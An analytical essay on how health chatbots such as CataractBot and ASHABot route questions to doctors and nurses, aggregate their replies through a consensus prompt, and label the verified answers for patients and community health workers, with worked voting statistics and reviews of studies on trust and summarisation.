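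Queues explain only part of the delay, especially in small services. CataractBot's seven experts received about 11 questions a day between them, so they rarely had a backlog. Responses still took 160 minutes on average, presumably because the experts were operating or seeing patients. Ho and Jain treat this as a feature of the design, because doctors can reply during a coffee break instead of in real time. The formula assumes that an expert is always available, so it gives the shortest wait a clinic could expect.

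### Making a question easy to answer

An expert who answers between patients needs to understand the question quickly. In *CataractBot*, each message to a surgeon contains the question, the draft reply, the documents it is based on and the patient's demographic details. A doctor in the first training session noticed that WhatsApp shows only the top of a message when someone replies to it, and suggested putting the question first and the patient's details after it. The bot also marks each question as pending or done, so a doctor can find the open ones without rereading everything.

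ASHABot's nurses got much less context, because the bot passed on the ASHA's words and nothing about the patient. A short form could supply some of what was missing. For a question about a dose, for example, the bot could ask whether the patient is the mother or the newborn, the patient's age or weight, and how urgent the question is before it contacts anyone. Answering two or three short questions would take the ASHA little time compared with the time that 30 people may spend reading the message.

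The original recording sometimes helped nurses understand a garbled transcript, but they were reluctant to play it in public. A voice can also reveal who is asking, which matters to an ASHA who uses the bot to avoid being judged. CataractBot did not store recordings, for privacy reasons. A compromise would be to send the recording only when the speech software has low confidence in a word, and to tell the asker that a nurse may hear it.

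Doctors need to be able to reply as quickly as they read, so CataractBot accepts rough fragments from them. A language model expands each fragment into a finished answer, which the doctor never sees. This means the doctor only has to respond once, but it relies on the model to expand the fragment correctly. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that the bot had incorporated every one properly. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. It could still be 1% or 2%, and a misread dose would reach the patient with a mark showing that the doctor had approved it. When a reply contains numbers, a quick confirmation from the doctor seems worth the extra tap.

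ASHABot's nurses could reply by voice or text, and 96.8% of their replies were text. They wanted to check each part before sending it, and many dictated through the phone's keyboard so that they could speak and still check the text. Writing still discouraged some of them. One nurse watched a YouTube video about the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy and understood the answer, but it was too long to summarise and she had no time to write it up, so the bot never received it. She might have replied if she could have forwarded the link for a doctor to check, or approved a draft.

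If the assistant drafted an answer from its general knowledge and asked the nurses to confirm it, more of them would probably respond, but a tired nurse may approve a plausible mistake. If three nurses approved the same wrong draft, their agreement would look like a consensus.

The most obvious gap in both systems is that the expert cannot ask a question back. CataractBot could not follow such an exchange, and it considered only the last two queries when it composed an answer. Having the bot collect missing details before it contacts the expert, as Sachdeva and colleagues propose, would also save time. If a doctor takes 160 minutes to send each response, one question back to the patient extends the wait to more than five hours, not counting the time the patient takes to reply.

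Asking the ASHA for more information is even harder with a pool, because five nurses may each want to know whether the pregnancy is high-risk. The bot would have to combine their questions, ask the ASHA once, and send her reply to everyone who had opened the message. A button labelled "I need more information", with a space to say what, would let a nurse request the missing details when she would otherwise ignore the question.

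### Why the nurses ignored prompts, and what might change that

Ramjee and colleagues found that, without any incentive to answer, most ANMs saw the bot as one more online task on top of their work. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions. Some thought many were too basic, and one asked why ASHAs with years of experience needed to ask them. Others did not reply because the questions were ambiguous or because they feared being blamed for a wrong answer.

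The nurses who replied had different motives. The most active one saw the questions as a challenge to her knowledge and resourcefulness, and another was glad that the bot reduced her time on YouTube. Some sent many answers because they wrongly believed that somebody would use them to evaluate their work, a belief the interviewers corrected. Part of the trial's modest reply rate may therefore have depended on a misunderstanding that a larger service could not and should not rely on.

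Ramjee and colleagues note that an earlier project paid the experts who contributed to a healthcare chatbot, but they question whether a service could sustain this. ASHABot received about 41 messages for every consensus answer, so if it had paid for each message, each final answer would have cost about 41 times that payment. Paying per message might also have encouraged quick, thoughtless replies. Paying only for replies that the software judges relevant would help with quality, but a nurse who sent a correct answer to a question that never reached a quorum would still deserve the money.

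They also suggest comparing each nurse's contribution with that of her peers, which has worked with other frontline health workers and costs almost nothing. But the nurses already worried that others would judge them, so the comparison could well make them avoid hard questions.

A daily limit on prompts protects the nurses' time but reduces the number of people available for each question. The ANMs in the trial received a little over four prompts a day. A limit of two would have given the bot 30 prompts a day for about 2.5 unanswered questions, enough to ask 12 nurses about each. With the reply rate unchanged at 15.2%, the chance of three replies would fall from 40% to 27%. The reply rate would have to rise to about 19% to make up for this, which seems achievable if nurses respond better to two prompts than to four, but nobody has tested this. A service can also offset the limit by recruiting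 more nurses, which the later pool of more than 500 ANMs allows.

The remedy the nurses asked for most clearly was feedback. They wanted to know whether they had been right, and they could not tell from the standard thank-you message. The bot often had no answer to check theirs against, which was why it had asked. The nurses then proposed that they at least see what the others had written. The software could show them this after they had replied, to prevent copying, and send everyone the final answer when there was one. In the trial it would have sent a final answer only 19 times, which is another reason to fix the quorum first.

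Experts could have fewer questions to answer if patients received information such as the surgery schedule before asking for it, as Sachdeva and colleagues propose. CataractBot's patients asked 38% of their logistical questions on the day before surgery, mostly about the next day's schedule. The bot's reminders may have made the load less even. It invited questions at 4 p.m. on five set days around the surgery, and patients asked more between 3 and 6 p.m. than in the early afternoon or at night, which left experts little of the working day to reply. Sending the invitations in the morning could move many of these questions to hours when experts are available.

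## Combining several replies into one answer

Once enough nurses have replied, ASHABot combines their few short, uneven messages into one answer that an ASHA can use. Ramjee and colleagues published the prompt (the written instructions for the language model) for this step. This single prompt tells the model to judge which replies are relevant, find contradictions, count votes and write the answer.

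### The consensus prompt step by step

The model receives the ASHA's question and a list of the nurses' replies, in Hindi, English or a mixture of the two. It first counts the replies that contain something relevant and, if there are fewer than three, returns "Consensus not reached." Otherwise it drops the irrelevant replies and looks for conflicts, meaning details "that cannot be simultaneously true." If it finds none, it merges the relevant information into one answer.

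For each conflict, the model counts how many nurses support each version and picks the one with the most support. It then writes the answer from the chosen versions, without mentioning the rejected ones or the disagreement. If any conflict is tied, the software asks more nurses before the model writes any answer. The model may not add information of its own and has to keep the answer as short and simple as possible.

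Ramjee and colleagues write that a consensus required agreement from at least three ANMs, but the prompt requires only three relevant replies, so two nurses can outvote a third. The "majority" in the prompt is actually a plurality, so an answer can win with less than half the votes. For example, if five nurses name four different doses, the dose named twice wins with 40% support.

The prompt also contains a short Python function that checks for ties. Unless the surrounding software runs it, the model has to simulate it, and language models sometimes miscount. Ordinary code could count reliably once the model has sorted the replies. Jain's slides on a later version show relevance filtering, conflict checking, voting and writing as separate steps, which would allow this.

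### Three worked examples

The prompt includes three examples of what the model should produce. The team may have invented them, since it refined the prompt on synthetic data, but anyone can use them to check the rules by hand.

In one example, an ASHA asks how to use Mala N, a contraceptive pill, and gets seven replies. One is just "yes". Four nurses say to start on the fifth day of the period, and four say to take one pill a day. The longest reply adds that a woman who misses a pill should take it as soon as she remembers. No other nurse mentions missed pills, but the advice goes into the consensus answer because nobody contradicts it, and the explanation attached to the answer describes the nurses' guidance as "unanimous". The advice may well be right, but it rests on one nurse's word, which the quorum of three was supposed to prevent, and the ASHA can't tell it apart from the advice that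 four nurses gave.

The combined answer also loses two other details. One nurse ends her reply by asking whether her answer is right, but her vote counts as much as anyone's. The longest reply says that each pack has seven black pills, while another nurse mentions red ones. They may mean the same dark pill, but under a strict reading of the rules this is a 1–1 tie that should have blocked the answer. The example ignores the difference and reports black, which is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide which contradictions matter.

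A stricter rule would require at least two nurses to support every claim. The pill answer would then keep only the starting day and the daily pill, and lose the useful part about missed pills. The software could avoid this by asking the other nurses for a one-tap yes or no on any claim that only one nurse supported.

In the pension example, an ASHA asks whether people with HIV receive a pension. Three nurses say yes and one says no. A fifth writes that they get free treatment worth up to 5 lakh (500,000) rupees. The consensus answer states that people with HIV are eligible for pensions and for the free treatment, which the ASHA had not asked about and only one nurse mentioned. It leaves out the "no". If the pension scheme has conditions, such as an income limit, "yes" and "no" could both be right for different patients. The ASHA would probably learn more from the reason behind the "no" than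 from the three "yes" replies.

The payment example has the opposite problem. An ASHA asks how much money a sterilisation brings and when it arrives. Four nurses say 600 rupees and one says 700. Two say the money takes one month, two say two months, and one gives no time. Because the timing is tied, the model returns "Consensus not reached", so the ASHA doesn't learn the amount either, although four of the five nurses agreed on it.

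One of the replies supporting 600 rupees mentions Janani Suraksha Yojana, a government scheme for hospital births, so it may describe a different payment. If the model had discarded that reply as irrelevant, the timing vote would have been 2–1 for one month, and the ASHA would have received a full answer instead of none.

None of the three examples tests a more dangerous case where the disputed details depend on each other. Suppose three nurses describe a course of tablets.

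| | Tablets per dose | Doses per day | Days | Total tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Nurse B | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Nurse C | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Winning versions | 2 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

Each detail has a 2–1 majority, so the prompt's rules produce an answer with twice as many tablets as any nurse recommended. Theorists of group decisions call this the doctrinal paradox. The remedy is to vote on the whole course as one item. Here that gives a three-way tie, so the question goes to more nurses.

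### How much a vote can add

If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p³ is the chance that all three are right and the other term is the chance that exactly two are. At p = 80% this gives 89.6%, so voting cuts the error rate roughly in half, from 20% to 10.4%. At p = 60% it gives only 64.8%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785: if every voter is right more often than not, adding voters brings the majority closer to certainty.

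The theorem also implies that when each nurse is more likely to be wrong than right, adding nurses makes the majority less accurate. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 15 only 21%. Nurses can be wrong this often when a mistake is widespread. One ASHA in the trial believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food, while the bot advised taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her ANM, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues count the bot as correct. If most nurses in the district share the ASHA's belief, a vote among them will confirm it.

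The margin matters more than the number of votes. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone replies, and that all nurses are equally accurate. The odds that the larger side is right are then

(p / (1 − p))ᵈ

where d is the difference in votes. A 2–1 result has a difference of one, so it is no more reliable than a single nurse's reply. The 3–1 vote on the HIV pension has a difference of two. It is 94% reliable if the nurses are right 80% of the time and 69% reliable if they are right 60% of the time. Nobody measured the ANMs' accuracy on the questions they received, so we don't know which figure is closer.

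Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose nurses must choose among five doses, and each nurse is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong doses at random. Among three nurses, the right dose gets at least two votes 64.8% of the time, a wrong dose does 11.2% of the time, and all three choose different doses the remaining 24%. A dose with at least two votes is therefore right about 85% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a majority answer to a yes-or-no question. The advantage shrinks if nurses tend to make the same mistake, such as giving the adult dose for a child.

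### Giving better experts more weight

Voting wastes information when some experts are much better than others. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority of the three is right 81.6% of the time, which is worse than asking the best expert alone.

The remedy is to weight the votes. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule for independent experts of known accuracy gives each one the weight

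w = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. The 95% expert gets a weight of 2.94 and each 60% expert 0.41. The two weaker experts together have 0.81, so they can't overrule the strong one, and it would take eight of them to do so. Their votes still affect how confident we should be. If both disagree with the 95% expert, the chance that she is right falls to about 89%. An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

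Estimating p is difficult. A clinic could test its nurses on questions that a doctor has already answered, but a small test gives unreliable weights. A nurse who gets ten out of ten would have an infinite weight and win every vote. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to her score reduces her weight to ln 11, or 2.40. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies another approach, in which judges set the weights according to how competent they think each expert is. In a clinic, the doctors who supervise the ANMs could be the judges, though they may mistake confidence for competence.

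Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. It starts by assuming that the majority was right on every question. From that, it estimates each expert's error profile, meaning how often she gives each reply for each possible true answer. It then uses the profiles to work out how likely each answer is to be the true one, updates the profiles, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For one question, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

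(share of questions whose true answer is k) × (chance that expert 1 replies as she did if k is true) × (the same for expert 2) × …

Suppose that half of all yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". Nurse A replies "yes" to 90% of questions whose true answer is yes and to 5% of those whose true answer is no. Nurses B and C each reply "no" to 40% of questions whose true answer is yes and to 70% of those whose true answer is no. On a new question, A says yes and the other two say no. The score for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the score for "no" is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.012. The method therefore gives "yes" a probability of about 85%, even though two of the three nurses said no.

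*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's method as an approximation of the best possible weighting when the correct answers are unknown. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote in a labelling task that included adversarial annotators, who tend to give wrong labels. Without them, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points. A simpler scheme, which gave each annotator a single reliability weight, did no better than majority voting when there were three annotators. Each person's vote made up a third of the consensus used to judge it, so even the adversarial annotators looked reliable.

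ASHABot has too little data to estimate error profiles, which need many replies to questions with the same fixed options. The replies in its trial were mostly free text on different questions. Question difficulty also distorts the estimates, because a nurse who attempts the hard questions looks worse than one who answers only the easy ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension that accounts for difficulty. It sets the chance of a right answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the person's ability and β is how easy the question is. Someone with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on a question with β = 1 and 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2.

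Until a service has enough data for such methods, a simpler rule may provide most of the benefit. The service could let a doctor's reply decide the answer and give nurses' replies equal weight.

### When experts share a source

All these formulas assume that experts make mistakes independently. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* calls this assumption quite unrealistic and gives the extreme case in which everyone votes the same way, so the group is no more accurate than one member.

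In ASHABot's trial, two ANMs who were neighbours discussed questions and answered them on each other's phones. When one received a question about the purpose of folic acid, they researched it together on Google, and the other nurse typed what she had learned into her neighbour's phone. If both phones had received the question, one web search could have supplied two of the three votes. The practice would also corrupt any record of each nurse's accuracy, because the software identifies nurses by their phone numbers. Most ANMs said they did not hesitate to ask others for help. This probably improves individual replies, but if three nurses ask the same doctor, all three replies may reflect only that doctor's opinion.

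When experts rely on the same source, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose that three nurses are each right 80% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and a unanimous "yes" or "no" is wrong 1.5% of the time. If they instead rely on the same source in half of all cases and give identical replies, the majority's accuracy falls to 84.8%, and a unanimous reply is wrong 13.7% of the time.

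Chatbots are likely to make this worse. A nurse with a smartphone can paste the question into a general-purpose assistant and send back its answer. If three nurses do this with the same assistant, ASHABot's consensus is that assistant's answer to a question ASHABot's own model had declined.

A simple safeguard would be to ask each nurse where her answer came from, with buttons for "my own training", "a doctor", "a colleague" and "the internet or an AI". The software could then count replies from the same doctor or website as one. Some nurses, especially those who fear being judged, would press the button that makes them look best, so their choice should not affect how anyone rates them.

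### How faithfully models write up the result

Even when the votes are sound, the model may misstate them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise the public's written opinions on policy and social questions. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's opinion. On a question about tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for the rest. Between randomly chosen groups, the difference was 0.001 to 0.002. The gap was about 0.02 on a more open question about how AI changes people's lives. The study suggests that models overlook these people's opinions partly because they state them with less confidence, as the nurse did when she asked whether her own answer was right.

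These summaries each covered 1,000 opinions, so the result may not apply to a handful of nurses. Small groups may not be easier to summarize, though, since average scores in the study's main test were lowest with ten opinions and rose until there were about 100.

Models also drop qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as "the drug helps patients" in place of "some patients in the trial improved", or a recommendation in place of a finding. Three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

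Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%. The Claude models were not significantly worse than the original abstracts. All ten models are now old, and current ones may do better, but such errors matter for a consensus answer. If a nurse writes that walking is safe "if the pregnancy is normal" and the model shortens this to "walking is safe", the result is dangerous. This is a risk for ASHABot, whose prompt asks for the shortest possible answer.

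A more reliable approach is to merge the experts' views before a model writes the answer. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. In their system, a model records each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. A formula then finds the set of verdicts that contradicts the critics least, and a language model only puts that set into words. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how well the summaries showed disagreements between critics, two small Llama models scored 1.18 and 3.25 when they combined the reviews themselves, and 6.42 and 6.79 when given the merged verdicts. GPT-5 scored 6.66 without the merged verdicts, so the method mainly helps weaker models.

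Another language model did the scoring, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that such judges can favour their own output or be influenced by the order of the texts. Aghaebe and colleagues also checked summaries of 50 films by hand and saw the same pattern.

Their formula would handle the payment example better than ASHABot's prompt did. It counts how many of the nurses' statements each possible answer contradicts. "600 rupees after one month" contradicts three statements, one on the amount and two on the timing. "600 rupees after two months" also contradicts three, and either answer with 700 rupees contradicts six. The two best answers are tied, so the formula averages them, which gives 600 rupees with the timing evenly split. The ASHA would learn the amount and that the date is uncertain.

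### What to do when experts disagree

When nurses disagree, ASHABot asks more nurses if their replies are tied and otherwise hides the disagreement. A service can also show the disagreement, send the question to someone senior, or let the experts see each other's replies and answer again.

Showing the disagreement is the quickest option. *ConflictScore* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt that tells the model to hedge where evidence varies, attribute claims to their sources and acknowledge conflicting views, which is nearly the opposite of ASHABot's prompt. For the payment question, this could produce "Four of five nurses say 600 rupees, but they disagree on whether it takes one month or two." An ASHA can plan around that, but she can do much less with "two nurses say 5 ml and one says 10 ml", because she has no way to choose between them and may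 have a sick child in front of her. For doses, the answer should say that the nurses disagreed and tell her whom to call.

A minority's warning can be worth including even when it is probably wrong. Suppose three nurses say a medicine is safe in pregnancy and one says it is not. ASHABot's prompt would drop the warning. If each nurse is right 80% of the time, the warning has about a 6% chance of being right. If leaving out a correct warning does 20 times as much harm as including a needless one, a warning is worth including whenever its chance of being right is above 4.8%.

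Disagreement can also mean that the question has more than one answer. If an ASHA asks for a dose without saying whether the patient is the mother or the newborn, three nurses may assume the mother and two the baby. A vote would return the mother's dose. The model should check whether the nurses made different assumptions before it counts their replies as opposing votes and, if so, ask the ASHA which one applies.

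Sending split votes to a senior expert takes longer but resolves them. The table assumes three nurses, yes-or-no questions, and a doctor who is right 95% of the time and sees only the questions the nurses disagree on.

| Accuracy of each nurse | Majority is right | Questions sent to the doctor | Unanimous replies that are right | Right overall, with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, independent | 89.6% | 48% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
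| 60%, independent | 64.8% | 72% | 77.1% | 90.0% |
| 80%, same source half the time | 84.8% | 24% | 86.3% | 88.4% |

With good, independent nurses, the arrangement is slightly more accurate than sending everything to the doctor and takes about half as much of the doctor's time. If all 264 deferred questions in ASHABot's trial had received three replies from such nurses, the doctor would have had a little over one question a day. With weak nurses, the doctor gets most of the questions and the final answers are still worse than the doctor's own. When nurses rely on the same sources, they agree on their mistakes, so the doctor sees few questions. Sending the doctor a random sample of unanimous answers as well would therefore be wise.

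The last option is to ask the experts a second time. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's replies and may then revise their own. A nurse who forgot about high-risk pregnancies can correct her answer when someone else mentions them, but she can also abandon a correct answer because the others disagree.

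Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when revision pays. If a share a of the first answers to yes-or-no questions is right, revising raises accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers that change) / (share of right answers that change) > a / (1 − a)

When nurses start at 80% accuracy, revising after seeing the others' replies helps only if they correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones. If they correct 30% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right ones, then out of 100 replies they correct six and make eight wrong, so accuracy falls to 78%. Nurses who start at 60% and revise at the same rates correct twelve and make six wrong, so their accuracy rises to 66%.

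Tang and Lin had five language models answer 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law with the relevant evidence provided, then told them that a specialist assistant disagreed, without giving reasons. Accuracy fell for all five, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. In a separate test, three models received the same opposing argument from either an unnamed assistant or one described as a specialist. They changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often when the assistant was described as a specialist. Language models may not behave as nurses do, but these results support Delphi's practice of hiding who said what, so that a nurse weighs a colleague's reason instead of deferring to her rank.

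Second-round agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the replies are no longer independent. The service should keep the first-round votes and use the second round mainly to collect reasons and missing conditions. Agreement is also weaker evidence if a model drafts a joint answer and keeps revising it until everyone accepts it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes this objection to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that does this with groups of citizens. People may accept a statement because they have reasoned their way to agreement, or because the model has found wording that nobody objects to. Nurses who disagree about a dose might all approve "give the recommended dose", which doesn't tell the ASHA how much to give.

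The main obstacle to a second round is time, because replies in the trial took more than a day on average and another round could take as long again. The later four-hour limit leaves no time for one. A second round makes more sense for answers saved for future use, because nobody is waiting for them.

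## Returning the answer: labels, waiting and trust

The software has to return the experts' answer to the asker, often hours after the question. Until then, it can send nothing, a provisional answer marked as unchecked, or an "I don't know" with a note that an answer will follow. The choice affects whether the asker waits, looks elsewhere or acts on a mistake.

### Before the expert replies

CataractBot sends patients a draft answer within seconds, with a question mark beside it. The question mark changes to a green tick if the surgeon approves the draft and to a red cross if not. The bot's designers had considered sending only verified answers, but hospital staff convinced them that patients left waiting would phone repeatedly or search the internet.

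*CataractBot* reports that experts marked 29.4% of the answers as wrong in the first deployment. However, 76.8% of their edits added missing information and 11.0% corrected a fact, so experts found a factual error in roughly 3% of all answers.

The harm from such an error depends on how soon the patient acts on it. In Ho and Jain's hair-washing example, the surgeon changes the wait in the draft from three days to two weeks. A correction that takes a few hours still reaches the patient well before the first shampoo. But one attendant pointed out that an answer about eye drops due every two hours is useless if it takes longer than that.

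A provisional answer therefore suits questions where the expert's verdict will probably arrive before the asker has to act. For high-risk care such as cancer treatment, *CataractBot* suggests sending only verified answers, although long waits might lead patients to turn elsewhere. It proposes a trial to compare the two designs.

A provisional answer also leaves the asker to decide whether to believe it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) call the expertise needed for this decision the "judgement burden" and argue that it weighs most on people who know the subject least. Some CataractBot users with urgent questions checked the unverified answer on Google.

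Answering "I don't know" avoids that burden, but if the assistant promises to reply later, it has to keep the promise. In ASHABot's trial, about 13 in 14 such questions never got a consensus answer. At that rate, the message should say that a reply is unlikely and that the ASHA should ask her supervisor. Sometimes the assistant can offer a useful general fact instead. One CataractBot user asked whether the operation would use general or local anaesthesia and was told "I don't know". The user would have preferred to hear that nearly all cataract operations at the hospital use local anaesthesia, even without confirmation for that patient.

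### Trust in the two deployments

ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they trusted ASHABot more because it told them when it could not answer. At first they asked it questions they could already answer, and checked other replies against handbooks or with ANMs and doctors. They checked less as the replies kept proving right. While visiting an anaemic pregnant woman at home, one ASHA asked the bot what the woman should eat and passed the list on immediately. Some ASHAs trusted the bot less when transcripts showed that it had misheard them.

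ASHAs also said that if the bot and their ANM disagreed, they would lean towards the bot. The bot's welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA said that whatever the government says is correct. ASHAs thought ANMs had only slightly more education than they did, and some had seen ANMs make mistakes. One remembered an ANM giving albendazole, a deworming drug, to a woman three months pregnant, although the usual time is the sixth month.

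In the two actual conflicts that ASHAs reported, the same ASHA rejected correct answers from the bot. One was the dispute over iron tablets, in which her ANM had backed her. In the other, she did not believe that helping victims of violence was part of her job. What ASHAs say they would do may not reliably predict what they do when a colleague contradicts a chatbot.

This preference matters for a relay because the nurses whose word the ASHAs discount also write the fallback answers. An ASHA may doubt her own ANM, then accept the same advice from three ANMs because it arrives under a government-backed name. The name is not a good reason to believe the advice, though the nurses' agreement may be.

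Patients seem to respond differently to doctors than to ANMs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) found that people who used AI to diagnose themselves rarely sided with it when a physician disagreed. Most asked for an explanation or saw another physician. The difference in training probably explains much of this contrast.

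In CataractBot's first deployment, one attendant said they trusted an answer only once it had the green tick, and that until then it was just a machine's. Six users said they trusted the bot because they trusted the hospital. Four users trusted the bot's unverified answers less after an expert had rejected one with a red cross. That reaction is sensible when the answer was wrong, but a red cross also appears when the surgeon only wants to add a detail. A separate mark for "correct but incomplete" would help patients distinguish the two cases.

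### Experiments on wording and labels

These accounts come from interviews, where people may be polite about a tool that the interviewers built. Experiments can test the effect of a label more directly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the eight. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth group had no AI, and most of them searched the internet.

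| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the correct answer | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

Personal hedges made people more accurate and less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped because they made people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

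ASHAs, by contrast, trusted their bot more because it sometimes replied "I don't know". It did so only about one time in six, and its other replies were mostly reliable. People in the experiment saw a hedge on half of the answers and still had to decide whether to believe those answers.

An answer's opening words can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a personal hedge, perhaps because they also saw an explanation and links. A hospital that wants patients to use a provisional answer while they wait should test its warning first, because a strong one may have the same effect as sending no answer.

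Other experiments varied who the advice seemed to come from. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four replies to patients' questions on topics such as giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy. The label named a physician, an AI or an AI supervised by a physician. In the first of two studies, people rated the replies as more reliable when the label named a physician than when it named an AI, by 0.28 standard deviations. This effect is small, so if ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the physician group is higher than a random one from the AI group only about 58% of the time.

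People rated advice from a physician-supervised AI no more reliable than advice from an AI alone. In the second study, with a sample representative of the UK population, people were also less willing to follow advice from either AI source. In reality, ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a physician had edited them, so the accurate label was one of the two that lowered trust.

That seems to conflict with the green tick's success in Bangalore, but the situations differ. Reis and colleagues' participants read about other people's problems and had no connection with the physician. CataractBot's users saw an unchecked answer later marked as checked, often by the surgeon about to operate.

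Later research has mostly confirmed that mentioning AI lowers trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated physicians. The physicians' average trustworthiness score fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66 when the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with a total of more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

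*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that people considered advice from a nurse more credible than the same advice from an AI, but that it mattered more whether the advice matched their expectations. This is a problem for a fallback whose answers correct a common mistake. An ASHA who believes iron tablets should be taken at night may doubt the right answer no matter who signs it.

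### A label that ASHAs liked and one that protected them

People may also trust a human label too much. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. The first stated it neutrally, the second described what most ASHAs in the area do, the third told the story of a fellow ASHA, and the fourth cited the health department. Each ASHA then saw four pieces of advice, about half of them wrong, and said whether she would follow them. The counts below combine routine questions with harder ones, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

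| Voice of the chatbot | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most local ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The ASHAs liked the fellow ASHA best, choosing her in 53 of 61 comparisons, and the health department least, choosing it in 11. They accepted nearly everything the fellow ASHA suggested. One had never heard the wrong vaccine advice she was given, but assumed it was an update because a colleague had supposedly said the same. The official voice reminded ASHAs of their training and made them slow down and compare.

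The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to put down to chance, although the samples are small and saying yes to a mock-up is easier than acting on advice in someone's home. A label that makes people comfortable can do more harm than one they dislike, so a service should test whether its users spot wrong answers, not only which label they prefer.

### When a green tick deserves trust

A "checked by a doctor" label is useful only if the doctor's check finds more errors than the label persuades askers to miss. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the share of those errors that askers would catch themselves if they saw a warning, and c the share that the expert catches. With a warning and no expert, the share of answers that mislead someone is

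e × (1 − a)

With an expert and a label that stops askers from checking, it is

e × (1 − c)

The label therefore helps only when c is greater than a. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and that warned askers would catch 30% of the errors. A warning then leaves 35 misleading answers. A careful expert who catches 80% of the errors leaves 10, but a hurried one who catches 20% leaves 40, which is worse than a warning with no expert. If askers still checked answers that carried the hurried expert's label, and caught 30% of the remaining errors, 28 would be left.

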